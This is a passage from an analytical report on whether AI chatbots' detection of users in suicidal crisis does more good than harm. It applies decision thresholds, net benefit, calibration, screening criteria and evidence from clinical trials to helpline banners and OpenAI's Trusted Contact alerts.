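The threshold also depends on how well the response works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. If a response does no good, *B* is zero and the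 threshold is 100%, so even a perfect detector would be useless.

In the drug example, the condition is a future event that treatment prevents only some of the time. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that the original rule can count such an event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. For these cases, they set the threshold at the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk. That version suits a detector whose target is a later suicide attempt. Suppose messaging a user's friend prevented one attempt in ten and did a thousandth as much harm as an attempt. The message would be worth sending if the user's risk of an attempt was above 1% (0.001 ÷ 0.1).

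Djulbegovic and colleagues also weight the harm by how much the particular patient minds it. A user who isn't out to their family might mind an alert ten times as much as most people would. Under the original rule, the threshold for alerting would then be 81% for that user instead of 30%. A single threshold for everyone can't account for this difference, but letting users choose whether to have a contact, and who it is, partly does.

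### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true flags and false alarms on one scale. Vickers and colleagues define it as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

where *w* is the threshold expressed as odds, which equals *C* ÷ *B*. The first part is the share of users whom the detector flags correctly. The second is the share it flags wrongly, with each false alarm counted at its harm relative to the good of a true flag. A net benefit of 1,000 per million users is as good as finding 1,000 people in crisis without a single false alarm.

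Net benefit is zero when the ratio of true flags to false alarms is *C* to *B*. True flags then make up *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*) of all flags, so the PPV equals the threshold. A detector therefore does more good than harm only if its PPV is above the threshold for the response it triggers.

A filter with the error rates measured on Verily's own messages (sensitivity 0.990, specificity 0.992) would correctly flag 1,485 of every million users and wrongly flag 7,988 at a prevalence of 0.15%, giving a PPV of about 16%. For a banner with a threshold of 1%, each false alarm counts as 1/99 of a true flag, so the net benefit is 1,485 − 81, or 1,404 per million users. For an alert with a threshold of 30%, each false alarm counts as 3/7 of a true flag, so the net benefit is 1,485 − 3,423, or −1,938 per million. The filter is therefore well worth using to show the banner, but using it to send alerts would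 do more harm than good.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. It also includes the option of giving the response to every user, and the hypothetical reviewers from earlier, who recognise 90% of true crises and dismiss 90% of false alarms. All the figures are illustrative and combine Verily's error rates with OpenAI's prevalence.

| Threshold for the response | Net benefit per million: filter alone | Filter, then reviewers | Response to everyone |
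|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,477 | 1,336 | 501 |
| 1% | 1,404 | 1,328 | −8,586 |
| 5% | 1,065 | 1,294 | −51,053 |
| 10% | 597 | 1,248 | −109,444 |
| 30% | −1,938 | 994 | −426,429 |

The reviewers dismiss about 7,190 false alarms and 149 real crises, or 48 false alarms for each crisis they miss. Review is worthwhile if a false alarm does more than 1/48 as much harm as a true flag does good, which is true of any response with a threshold above about 2%. A banner should therefore appear at once, while an alert to a relative should wait for a reviewer. Anthropic already shows Claude's banner without review, and OpenAI already requires review for Trusted Contact. The calculation leaves out the reviewers' pay and the loss of privacy, both of which count against review.

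In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for cases like this, one above which a further test is worth doing and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without it. For the alert that needs a 30% probability of crisis, the hypothetical reviewers are useful when the probability before review is between about 4.5% and 79%. Below that range, the probability would not reach 30% even if a reviewer agreed with the flag, and above it, the probability would stay over 30% even if a reviewer dismissed the flag.

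Each response therefore needs its own threshold, even if one classifier triggers them all. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* applies the same reasoning to hospital models, whose PPV is too low to justify involuntary holds but not too low for low-risk interventions. In 2025, OpenAI said it would not refer self-harm cases to police at all, which amounts to setting a threshold that no flag can reach.

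### The last flags and the meaning of a score

The PPV is an average across all flags, so it can be above the threshold even when the detector's cut-off is in the wrong place. The lowest-scoring flags may be far less accurate than the rest, and a company could do better by dropping them.

The Ash audit shows how large this difference can be. In September, when one positive verdict was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, 16% of the conversations they received were true cases (45 of 276). In December, when the auditors required three positive verdicts, 51% were (35 of 68). If the two samples were otherwise alike, the looser rule meant reading 208 more conversations to find 10 more cases, so only about 5% of the extra flags were right. Someone willing to read ten conversations to find one missed crisis would have accepted the September average of about one in six, but not the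 rate of about one in 21 among the extra conversations. The 5% is a rough estimate, since a difference of ten cases between two samples could easily be chance.

To use the threshold rule on individual conversations, a company also needs scores that are true probabilities. Statisticians call a model calibrated if, among the people it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to be cases. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave its ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and probably decline a biopsy.

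Calibration is a common weakness in suicide prediction. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had checked calibration for only 15. For 41 models, developers had corrected for the rarity of cases, for example by removing non-cases or duplicating cases in the training data. These corrections inflate the predicted risks, but developers later adjusted only one of the 41 models back to the real prevalence.

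The same mistake would have large effects in a chatbot. Suppose a company trains a classifier on messages, half of which are crises, as in Verily's test set, and the scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1. If only 0.15% of users are in crisis, the true odds are 666 times lower, so the probability of a crisis is about 13%. At a score of 30%, the true probability would be about 0.06%, so a company that set its alert threshold there would be sending alerts for users who had only that chance of being in crisis.

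### Giving the response to everyone

Any detector has to beat both doing nothing and giving everyone the crisis response. In Vickers and colleagues' biopsy example, 25 of 100 men have aggressive cancer, and a new marker finds 22 of them while sparing 25 men an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying all 100 men is still slightly better, with a net benefit of 16.7 per hundred against 16.4 for the marker.

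The simple policy does well there because a quarter of the men have the disease. If a chatbot gave the crisis response to everyone, almost all the people who received it unnecessarily would be people the detector would not have flagged. Among a million users, this would reach the 15 people in crisis whom Verily's filter misses, but it would also add about 990,500 unneeded displays. That is better than the filter only if the harm of an unneeded display is less than about 1/66,000 of the benefit of a needed one.

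If a pop-up takes three seconds to dismiss, 66,000 of them take 55 hours. Some people would accept taking up 55 hours of strangers' time to show a helpline number to one more person in crisis, if the number was likely to help. But this calculation assumes that the pop-up works just as well when it is everywhere, and everyone would soon stop reading a pop-up they saw every week.

The figure of 66,000 also depends on a very sensitive filter. With the same specificity but a sensitivity of 60%, roughly what the random sample suggested for Ash's classifier, the simple policy is still better if the harm of an unneeded display is less than about 1/1,650 of the benefit of a needed one. A company that overestimates its detector's sensitivity will therefore reject the simple policy too readily.

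A real decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, shows a similar pattern. *Identifying key risk factors* studied the 30-day risk of self-harm or suicide among people prescribed medication for opioid dependence. It found that screening everyone did about as well as using a prediction model at thresholds up to 0.06%, and worse above that. A 0.06% threshold means being willing to screen nearly 1,700 people to find one case, so the model would have been useful to anyone with a lower limit.

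### When the number of staff sets the threshold

The threshold rule assumes that the company can give every worthwhile response. That assumption fails when people have to review the flags. With 800 million users, the filter would raise 7.6 million flags a week, and reading them at five minutes each would take roughly 15,800 full-time reviewers.

A team of 200 could read 96,000 flags a week, about one in eighty. The company would have to raise the threshold until there were no more flags than the team could read, whatever the values of *B* and *C*. Even if every remaining flag was a true case, the team would see at most 8% of the 1.2 million users in crisis.

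Trusted Contact avoids most of this problem because it covers only adults who have opted in and named a contact. If 1% of users did so (an invented figure), the same filter would send about 76,000 flags a week to review, enough work for about 160 people. People who opt in may have crises more often than others, which would lengthen the queue, but OpenAI looks for serious safety concerns, a narrower target than Verily's, which could shorten it. Aiming to finish reviews within an hour also requires night staff and spare capacity for busy periods.

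Hospitals often set thresholds by capacity too. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020) wanted to offer intensive case management to American veterans leaving psychiatric wards. About 3 in 1,000 hospitalisations ended in suicide within a year, and there were too few trained staff to follow every patient. Offering the programme to the 5% at highest predicted risk would have reached 22% to 32% of those who died by suicide, depending on the prediction period. Over a year, the PPV was 1.2%.

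A rule such as "the top 5%" would select the same number of people even if everyone's risk doubled after a disaster, whereas a threshold based on probability would bring more people into the programme. A review team with a fixed number of staff has the same limitation as the 5% rule, so it would be most selective in the weeks with the most crises.

### The dispute over suicide prediction

Psychiatrists have argued for years about whether to use risk scores to decide who gets care. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of patients, the algorithms flagged about 45% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, with a specificity of 93% to 95%. The PPV was 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm treated in hospital.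 Spittal and colleagues judged this too low for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. The algorithms did no better than older questionnaires and clearly met only one of twelve standard principles for a screening programme.

One proposed alternative to predicting risk in people who come to hospital after self-harm is to assess every patient's needs, treat what can be changed and provide aftercare that has been shown to work. Nielssen and colleagues had already argued for a "universal precaution" of trying to give all patients adequate care. National guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments for prediction, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*.

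Defenders of prediction accept that the PPVs are low but argue that prediction can still be useful. In 2019 Ronald Kessler responded to an earlier review by arguing that a prediction's value also depends on how bad the outcome is and how well the intervention works. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, add that the PPV changes with the cut-off, and that critics should look at calibration and net benefit instead. They would give clinicians a probability and let the threshold vary with the decision. For instance, clinicians might require a higher predicted risk before admitting a patient who has strong support at home. Fazel led the development of two of the tools they defend, OxMIS and OxSATS.

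Ross, Zuromski and colleagues quantified this argument in 2021 in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They modelled American adults with a family doctor, of whom about 174 in 100,000 attempt suicide each year. Every patient the tool flagged would have a short appointment costing $76. They would then receive either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 and cut attempts by 17%, or cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and cut them by 53%.

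Ross and colleagues counted an intervention as cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for $150,000 or less. To meet that standard, the phone calls needed a model with a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 0.8% for suicide attempts, and the therapy needed 1.7%. Existing models had PPVs of 2% to 6%. They compared their thresholds with the treatment of irregular heartbeat, for which American guidelines recommend blood thinners at a yearly stroke risk of 0.6% to 2%.

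The results match the threshold rule's predictions. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's risk, the PPV required for the phone calls hardly changed, because *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*) doesn't include prevalence. When they halved the effect of the calls, the required PPV doubled to 1.6%.

Spittal and colleagues object that a tool with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people it misses could have benefited. This is a good reason to keep offering ordinary care to patients with low scores, but a weaker reason to avoid phoning patients with high scores, who may benefit even if the tool misses others.

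The two sides also assume very different thresholds. Spittal and colleagues thought the PPV would be clinically useful only when accuracy and prevalence together bring it to about 78%. By the threshold rule, that implies an unneeded intervention does about three and a half times as much harm as a needed one does good. This might be true when the intervention is locking someone in a psychiatric ward, but it is hard to believe when it is a phone call.

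They also have different patients in mind. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm come back for it within a year, which is far above the 0.8% that justified phone calls in Ross and colleagues' model. A typical algorithm's negative result would lower that risk only to about 10%, so every one of these patients should get the calls whatever the score, and Spittal and colleagues are right that the score is unnecessary. In primary care, the average yearly risk of an attempt is about 0.17%, which is too low to justify calling everyone, and a score could pick out the patients worth calling. (The comparison is an illustration, since the calls may cost and achieve something different in each group.)

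The case for prediction in primary care still rests on a model. At a stricter limit of $50,000 per healthy year, a tool would need a sensitivity of 57% at 95% specificity to justify the phone calls, and none of the three existing tools that Ross and colleagues examined reached it. The trials behind their estimates mostly involved people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt, and the model left out possible harms such as stigma. Ross and colleagues therefore supported pilot projects but called large-scale use of any particular tool premature. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improved patients' outcomes.

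### From medical records to chat

ChatGPT is more like primary care than a hospital ward because few of its users are in crisis in a given week. Giving everyone an expensive response is therefore not feasible, and a way to choose who receives one is useful. The threshold rule, the need for calibration and the limits of staffing apply to chat unchanged.

The PPVs don't carry over so easily, because the chatbot detector's PPV of 16% is the chance that a flagged user is in crisis now, not the chance of a later attempt or death. If 5% (an invented figure) of the flagged users in crisis attempted suicide within a year, they would make up about 0.8% of all flagged users. That matches the level that Ross and colleagues required for phone calls, but is far below the 16% that Spittal and colleagues found for self-harm.

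The 0.8% threshold depends on an appointment, a written safety plan and an average of 3.7 calls over six months. A helpline banner provides none of these, so the figure doesn't apply to it. A banner also costs far less than a nurse's time. Both *B* and *C* are therefore smaller, and without evidence on how much a banner helps, nobody can tell whether its threshold should be higher or lower than 0.8%.

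The threshold also depends on whose benefits and harms the company counts. A missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit and newspaper stories, whereas most false alarms lead to no more than a complaint on Reddit. A company that worried mainly about its own exposure would set the threshold lower than its users might want. But it also loses money if interventions drive customers away, and OpenAI removed distress routing for free users, who preferred the standard chat. Outsiders can't judge which pressure is stronger unless the company publishes its threshold for each response and the PPV of the flags above it.

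## Whether being detected helps the person

Even a perfect detector is useless if the response to its flags doesn't help the person. Experts on medical screening have made this point for more than fifty years, and their best-known list of criteria requires that a treatment exist before screening begins.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

In 1968 James Wilson, a medical officer at the British health ministry, and Gunner Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, published ten criteria for deciding which conditions to screen for. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) reports that they considered the criteria especially important when a public agency does the screening, because more can go wrong than when a patient's own doctor does it. An AI company resembles the patient's own doctor even less than a public agency does.

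Others have revised the list many times. Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues (2018), in *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process*, found 41 versions containing 367 different principles, which they reduced to 12 with the help of screening experts. Six of the 12 are about how to run a programme, compared with three of the original ten. The table applies the original criteria, and then four points from the later versions, to chatbot crisis detection.

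| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Met | OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users write openly about suicidal plans or intent in a week |
| Its natural history is understood | Unmet | People move in and out of danger, and nobody can reliably tell who will attempt suicide |
| It has a recognisable early stage | Met for some people | Many write about suicide before acting, but others act on impulse or tell nobody |
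| There is a suitable test | Unknown | Most published scores rate replies to test conversations, not detection in real use |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Unknown | Some users resent it, but the surveys are small |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Unmet | Companies look for different things, and clinicians disagree about the same text |
| There is an accepted treatment | Unknown for banners and alerts | Some treatments work in clinics, but a chatbot doesn't provide them |
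| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Unknown | Many countries have helplines, but it is unclear how many extra callers they could take |
| The cost is in proportion to other medical spending | Unknown | The calculation needs an estimate of the benefit |
| Case-finding is a continuing process | Met | The software scans conversations all the time |
| *Later:* people can make an informed choice | Met for Trusted Contact, unmet for banners | Only Trusted Contact is opt-in |
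| *Later:* cut-off points are defined and agreed | Unknown | Outsiders don't know the thresholds |
| *Later:* good evidence shows that benefits outweigh harms | Unmet | The trials described below tested other responses |
| *Later:* the programme sets goals and checks its performance | Unknown | OpenAI aims to review alerts within an hour, but that is a measure of speed |

Other people might reach different verdicts when applying the Wilson and Jungner screening criteria. *Wilson and Jungner Revisited* (Schnabel-Besson, Mütze and colleagues, 2024) reviewed criticisms of the criteria, mostly from newborn screening, and found repeated complaints that the wording is imprecise and that nobody can measure whether a programme meets them.

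WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) distinguishes screening from early diagnosis, which tries to reach people with symptoms sooner. By its definitions, showing a banner to someone who types that they want to die is closer to early diagnosis. Early diagnosis still requires a treatment, and a programme begins by finding out what keeps people from getting care and by building up the services that will receive them.

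A more elaborate test may gain little, though developers tend to work on the test. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, tried to predict suicide attempts from the health records of three million Americans. When their most complex model flagged the riskiest 1% of visits to mental health specialists, it caught 18% of the visits that were followed by an attempt within 90 days, with a PPV of 11%. A much simpler model caught 16%, with a PPV of 10%. Most of the uncertainty about whether detection is worthwhile concerns what happens after someone is flagged.

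### Screening in emergency departments

The ED-SAFE study (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, 2017) followed 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or actively considered it in the week before they came to one of eight American emergency departments. To compare screening alone with screening followed by more help, the departments began with usual care, then started screening every patient, and finally added an intervention for those at risk.

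In the last phase, a doctor was supposed to reassess the risk and nurses to give the patient a safety plan to fill in. Over the next year, advisers, most of them psychologists, phoned the patient up to seven times for 10 to 20 minutes. They could also phone a partner, relative or friend up to four times.

| | Usual care | Screening | Screening plus intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients followed | 497 | 377 | 502 |
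| Attempted suicide within a year | 22.9% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| Attempts per patient | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Deaths by suicide | 2 | 0 | 3 |

As the share of patients with a documented screening rose from 26% to 84% over the three phases, the share identified as at risk rose from 2.9% to 5.7%, according to *Improving Suicide Risk Screening and Detection in the Emergency Department*. But suicide attempts hardly changed until the departments added the intervention. For every 22 patients in that phase, one fewer attempted suicide.

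The lack of an effect from screening alone is weaker evidence against screening than it seems. In all three phases, Miller and colleagues followed only patients whose risk staff had already recognised. The comparison therefore largely left out people whom only the questionnaire would have found, who stood to gain most from screening. The researchers also phoned patients in every phase to ask about suicide and connected anyone in danger to a hotline, which may have reduced the differences between phases.

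The evidence for the intervention has problems too. Miller and colleagues did not assign patients to the phases at random, so other changes between 2010 and 2013 may explain the result. The result was also borderline. The number of attempts fell by 28% in the main analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from no reduction to a 48% reduction. There were too few deaths to tell whether the intervention saved lives.

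Staff often left out parts of the intervention. Doctors recorded using the new assessment form with only 17 patients, and 37% of the patients who took the first phone call said they had received a written safety plan. About 61% of patients completed at least one call, and those who did usually completed about six. The advisers left voicemails and sent personal letters to people they couldn't reach. Miller and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the parts, but the most likely explanation for any benefit is the repeated contact, which a helpline banner doesn't provide.

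The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors on prevention, found insufficient evidence to tell whether the benefits of suicide screening outweigh the harms. It reached this conclusion for children and teenagers in 2022 and for adults in 2023, and recommended neither for nor against screening. It did recommend screening adults and teenagers for depression, which has established treatments.

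### When software flags patients to staff

American veterans' hospitals run a programme called REACH VET, which uses a statistical model to find the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide. Staff then contact these patients and review their care. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people before and after the programme began. According to Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, that evaluation found fewer nonfatal attempts but no link between the programme and deaths by suicide.

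*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide and had a PPV for death of 0.05%. Even if staff had saved every patient the model flagged, they would have prevented only about 2% of the suicides. At that PPV, five of every 10,000 flagged patients die, so an evaluation could easily miss the effect of a programme that saved one or two of them.

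An alert can also fail because the person who receives it does nothing. Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center compared two kinds of alert in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), a randomised trial with 561 neurology patients. When the software flagged a patient as high risk, the clinician saw either a pop-up that interrupted their work or a notice that didn't. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of cases with the pop-up and 4% with the notice, according to HealthDay's *Interruptive clinical decision support prompts more suicide risk assessments* (2025).

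The trial shows that an alert's design can greatly affect whether anyone acts on it. It doesn't show that the assessments prevented any attempts, and Walsh and colleagues called for larger trials to test that. A trusted contact who gets an email from ChatGPT is in a similar position to those clinicians, but has no training and may overlook the email in a full inbox.

### Getting people to use a helpline

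The trial closest to a chatbot's helpline banner ran in 2017 on Koko, an app where users helped each other with negative thoughts. Jaroszewski, Morris (a co-founder of Koko) and Nock tested whether a few extra messages would get more people in crisis to use the services the app listed (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, 2019).

Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its app at sign-up. Classifiers, with human moderators for the less certain cases, later flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. All of these users saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, the app then asked how likely they were to use one. Those who didn't answer "very likely" could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. Of the treatment users who later completed the follow-up, only 22%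 had answered "very likely."

Just over half of these reluctant users said they only wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. The app told users worried about the police that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. Several hours later, it asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List of services only | List plus extra messages |
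|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Used a service, as a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Used a service, if nobody who failed to answer did | 16.1% | 20.5% |

The extra messages seem to have worked. They cost almost nothing and could easily be added to a chatbot. It isn't clear which part of them helped, since users who read about more of their worries were no more likely to use a service. Just asking people how likely they were to seek help may have prompted some to seek it.

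But both groups saw the list, so the trial can't show whether a list is better than nothing. The trial also relied on what people reported within hours, and only 41% of flagged users answered. Those at high risk were slightly less likely to answer than the others. Jaroszewski and colleagues did not measure suicide attempts or deaths.

Koko's flags were probably correct less often in the trial than in testing, because crises were rarer. In a test on more than 10,000 posts, the classifiers had a sensitivity of 64%, a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 90%, which implies that about 22% of the test posts were crises. In the trial, Koko flagged 5.4% of the users who posted. With the same error rates, the PPV would have been about 65%, and 65.5% of flagged users did say they were in crisis. This estimate is illustrative, because it applies error rates measured on posts to users. Some people may also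 have denied a real crisis, since 41% of those who said the flag was wrong and answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service.

A banner might achieve little even if it works, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis see one and 16% use a service because of it, which is a generous assumption because some would have used one anyway. Suppose also that 5% of those who use the service would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and that the service prevents one in ten of these attempts (both figures are invented). The banner would then prevent 0.8 attempts, or one for every 1,250 people in crisis who saw it. If only 16% of flags were true cases, as in the Verily illustration, the company would have to show about 7,800 banners to prevent one attempt. This may still be worthwhile because a banner costs so little, but a trial would have to replace the invented figures.

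All of this assumes that the user gets the referral, which is usually but not always true, as DistressBench found.

### An alert that few people know about

Trusted Contact could provide something closer to the human contact in ED-SAFE, but only for users who know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reported that the feature was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. When a colleague opened a new account, the app let her choose a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app.

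OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to users whose messages show suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is a poor time to set it up, because the feature doesn't work until the contact accepts an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

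Some people will not sign up for Trusted Contact even if they know about it. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told a reporter that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. But people in peer support groups who had survived attempts or lived with suicidal thoughts had asked for something like Trusted Contact. They wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

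At the launch, OpenAI cited expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This makes it plausible that alerting a contact could help, but it doesn't show that a short automated message creates a connection. The announcement included no data on what contacts do after receiving one. None of the trials described here measured suicide attempts or deaths after a chatbot showed a helpline or alerted someone.

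### Why a useless programme can look successful

Without a trial, a company that judges its programme by what happens to the people it flags could credit it with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Most suicidal crises pass without any intervention from a chatbot, and people write the most alarming messages when they feel worst, so many would be better a week later. In ED-SAFE, 77% of patients who received usual care made no suicide attempt in the following year. A hospital that had followed only the patients who received the new intervention could have reported that 82% made no attempt, although that was only about five percentage points better than usual care.

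People who accept help also differ from those who don't. On Koko, 69% of the users who said they were very likely to use a service later did so, compared with 43% of the reluctant users, though both groups had seen the same list. Users who name a trusted contact in ChatGPT have at least one person they trust and were organised enough to find the setting. They might well attempt suicide less often than other users even if ChatGPT never messaged that contact.

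Detectors also have more chances to catch long crises than short ones. Suppose 500 people have a crisis that lasts a day, another 500 have one that lasts a month, and all of them open the chatbot once a week. The company could see nearly all of the long crises but only about 71 of the short ones, so about 88% of the crises it could detect would be long. (These figures are invented.)

In cancer screening, this effect, which WHO calls length-time bias, makes programmes look better than they are, because slow-growing tumours are both easier to catch and less deadly. The direction of the bias is less certain for suicidal crises, since someone who is in danger for months has more time to make an attempt. But a person who goes from calm to an attempt in an hour may never write anything to the chatbot, and so won't be flagged. A company that counts attempts only among flagged users will leave out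 some of the most dangerous crises.

Comparing results before and after a launch is also unreliable, because other things change at the same time. A fall in reported attempts could come from a new model, since chatbot companies replace their models every few months, or from a change in who uses the chatbot or how the company counts attempts. A rise in detected cases is also weak evidence that detection helps people. In Italy, more screening for thyroid cancer led doctors to find many more cases, but the death rate stayed the same.

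### How to run a fair test

A company could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who gets a new response. It would assign each user to one of two groups before the detector flags anyone, and run the same detector in both. Everyone flagged would get the current response, including the helpline, and flagged users in one group would also get something new, such as a message the next day asking whether they had reached anyone. Crises would subside on their own just as often in both groups, and both would contain the same mix of willing users and long crises.

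The researchers would have to include everyone in the comparison from their first flag onwards, whether or not they read the message. If they counted only the people who replied, they would again be comparing willing users with the rest. They also couldn't use later flags as the outcome, because a message that led people to keep quiet would look like a success.

Finding enough people for a trial would be easy. Suppose 0.8% of flagged users attempt suicide within a year, as in an earlier illustration, and the new message prevents a tenth of those attempts. A trial would need about 185,000 flagged users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On ChatGPT, a filter with the error rates measured on Verily's own messages would flag that many in less than a day. Suicide prevention trials almost never have enough participants to measure deaths, but a chatbot company could run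 one that does.

Learning what happened to these users is harder. A survey a year later would miss most of them, including everyone who had died, so the company would need permission to link accounts to hospital and death records.

A trial of Trusted Contact needs a different design, because a company can't promise a user an alert and then withhold it at random. It could instead invite a random half of new users to set up the feature when they join. Nobody would lose anything, since new users don't currently seem to get an invitation. But most people would ignore the invitation. If 10% accepted, and alerts prevented a tenth of their attempts, attempts among all invited users would fall by only 1%. The trial would then need about 19 million flagged users in each group, which only the largest companies could manage.

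The main ethical objection to a randomized trial is that one group goes without something that might save lives. The objection would be strong if researchers knew that the new response worked, but they don't, and an alert to the wrong relative could do serious harm. Companies also often release features gradually, as OpenAI did with Trusted Contact, and choosing at random who gets a feature first would delay it no longer than an ordinary gradual release. An independent board should still be able to stop the trial if one group does clearly worse, as a board set up by the US National Institute of Mental Health could in ED-SAFE.

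Consent is a harder problem. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, and Harvard's ethics board approved the analysis of the anonymous data. Even so, Jaroszewski and colleagues considered how much users should know about such experiments an open question. Koko was later heavily criticized for another experiment on users at risk, which it ran as "nonhuman subjects research", without some of the usual protections. Experts' descriptions of that experiment ranged from "distasteful" to "inexcusable", according to a Motherboard article reposted on downes.ca. Morris replied that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part.

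He was probably right that some people would have refused, but that is a reason to ask for consent early rather than not at all. A company could ask when people sign up, long before any crisis, and randomise only those who agree. The results might not apply to people who refused, but the comparison between the randomised groups would still be fair.

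## The prevention paradox and whether it holds for chatbot users

The trials described above all tested responses to people whom staff, a statistical model or a classifier had already picked out. Even a response that always worked could prevent only the suicides of people the detector flags. Whether those people account for most suicides among chatbot users depends on how risk is spread across users. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose raised the same question about medical screening in a 1985 paper and concluded that the people at highest risk often account for only a small share of cases.

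### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose separated two questions that doctors tend to merge. One is why a particular person falls ill when their neighbour doesn't, which concerns the causes of cases. The other is why a disease is common in one population and rare in another, which concerns the causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases arise.

He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged civil servants in London with that of Kenyan nomads. He thought the variation within each group was mainly genetic. But the whole range was higher in London, where hypertension was common, than among the nomads, who had none. A researcher could learn exactly why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why hypertension was so common in London.

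Among chatbot users, the causes of individual suicides include depression, earlier attempts and recent losses. The causes of incidence would include anything that raises or lowers risk for users in general. How a chatbot replies to someone in despair could be one of them, though nobody has measured how much it matters.

Each question has a matching approach to prevention. Rose's high-risk strategy is to find and protect the most susceptible people, and its counterpart for chatbots is targeted detection. His population strategy aims to reduce everyone's exposure to the cause. Its counterpart is a population-wide design change, which alters the chatbot for every user without first sorting them by risk.

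### What Rose saw in each strategy

The high-risk strategy gives people advice that fits them, so patients and doctors take it seriously. In one of Rose's trials, researchers screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of high risk, and counselled half of them. Many gave up smoking because they knew they had a special reason to. The strategy also directs limited time to where it is most needed, and it makes side effects easier to justify because people at high risk have more to gain.

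Most of this applies to crisis detection, since no company could give every user an hour of a reviewer's time or alert a relative of every user. The point about motivation applies less well, because the civil servants had learned something new about their health, whereas someone who types that they want to die already knows it. Most flagged Koko users who answered the follow-up had not been very likely to use the listed services.

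Rose's first objection to the strategy was that screening is costly, needs repeating, and tends to attract the people at least risk. It also finds many borderline cases for whom doctors have no suitable treatment. The strategy leaves the causes of disease in place, so every generation needs screening again. It also asks people to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends, which few manage for long. Finally, screening is poor at predicting who will become ill. In a British study of heart disease, men with both risk factors and early signs of the disease made up 2% of the total and had 12% of the heart attacks. Even in this group, 78% had no heart attack in the next five years.

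The population strategy can remove a cause, and small changes across a whole population can have a large effect. Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mmHg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. Once a new habit is normal, people no longer need to be persuaded to adopt it. A chatbot company doesn't need to persuade users at all, because they get a new model without doing anything.

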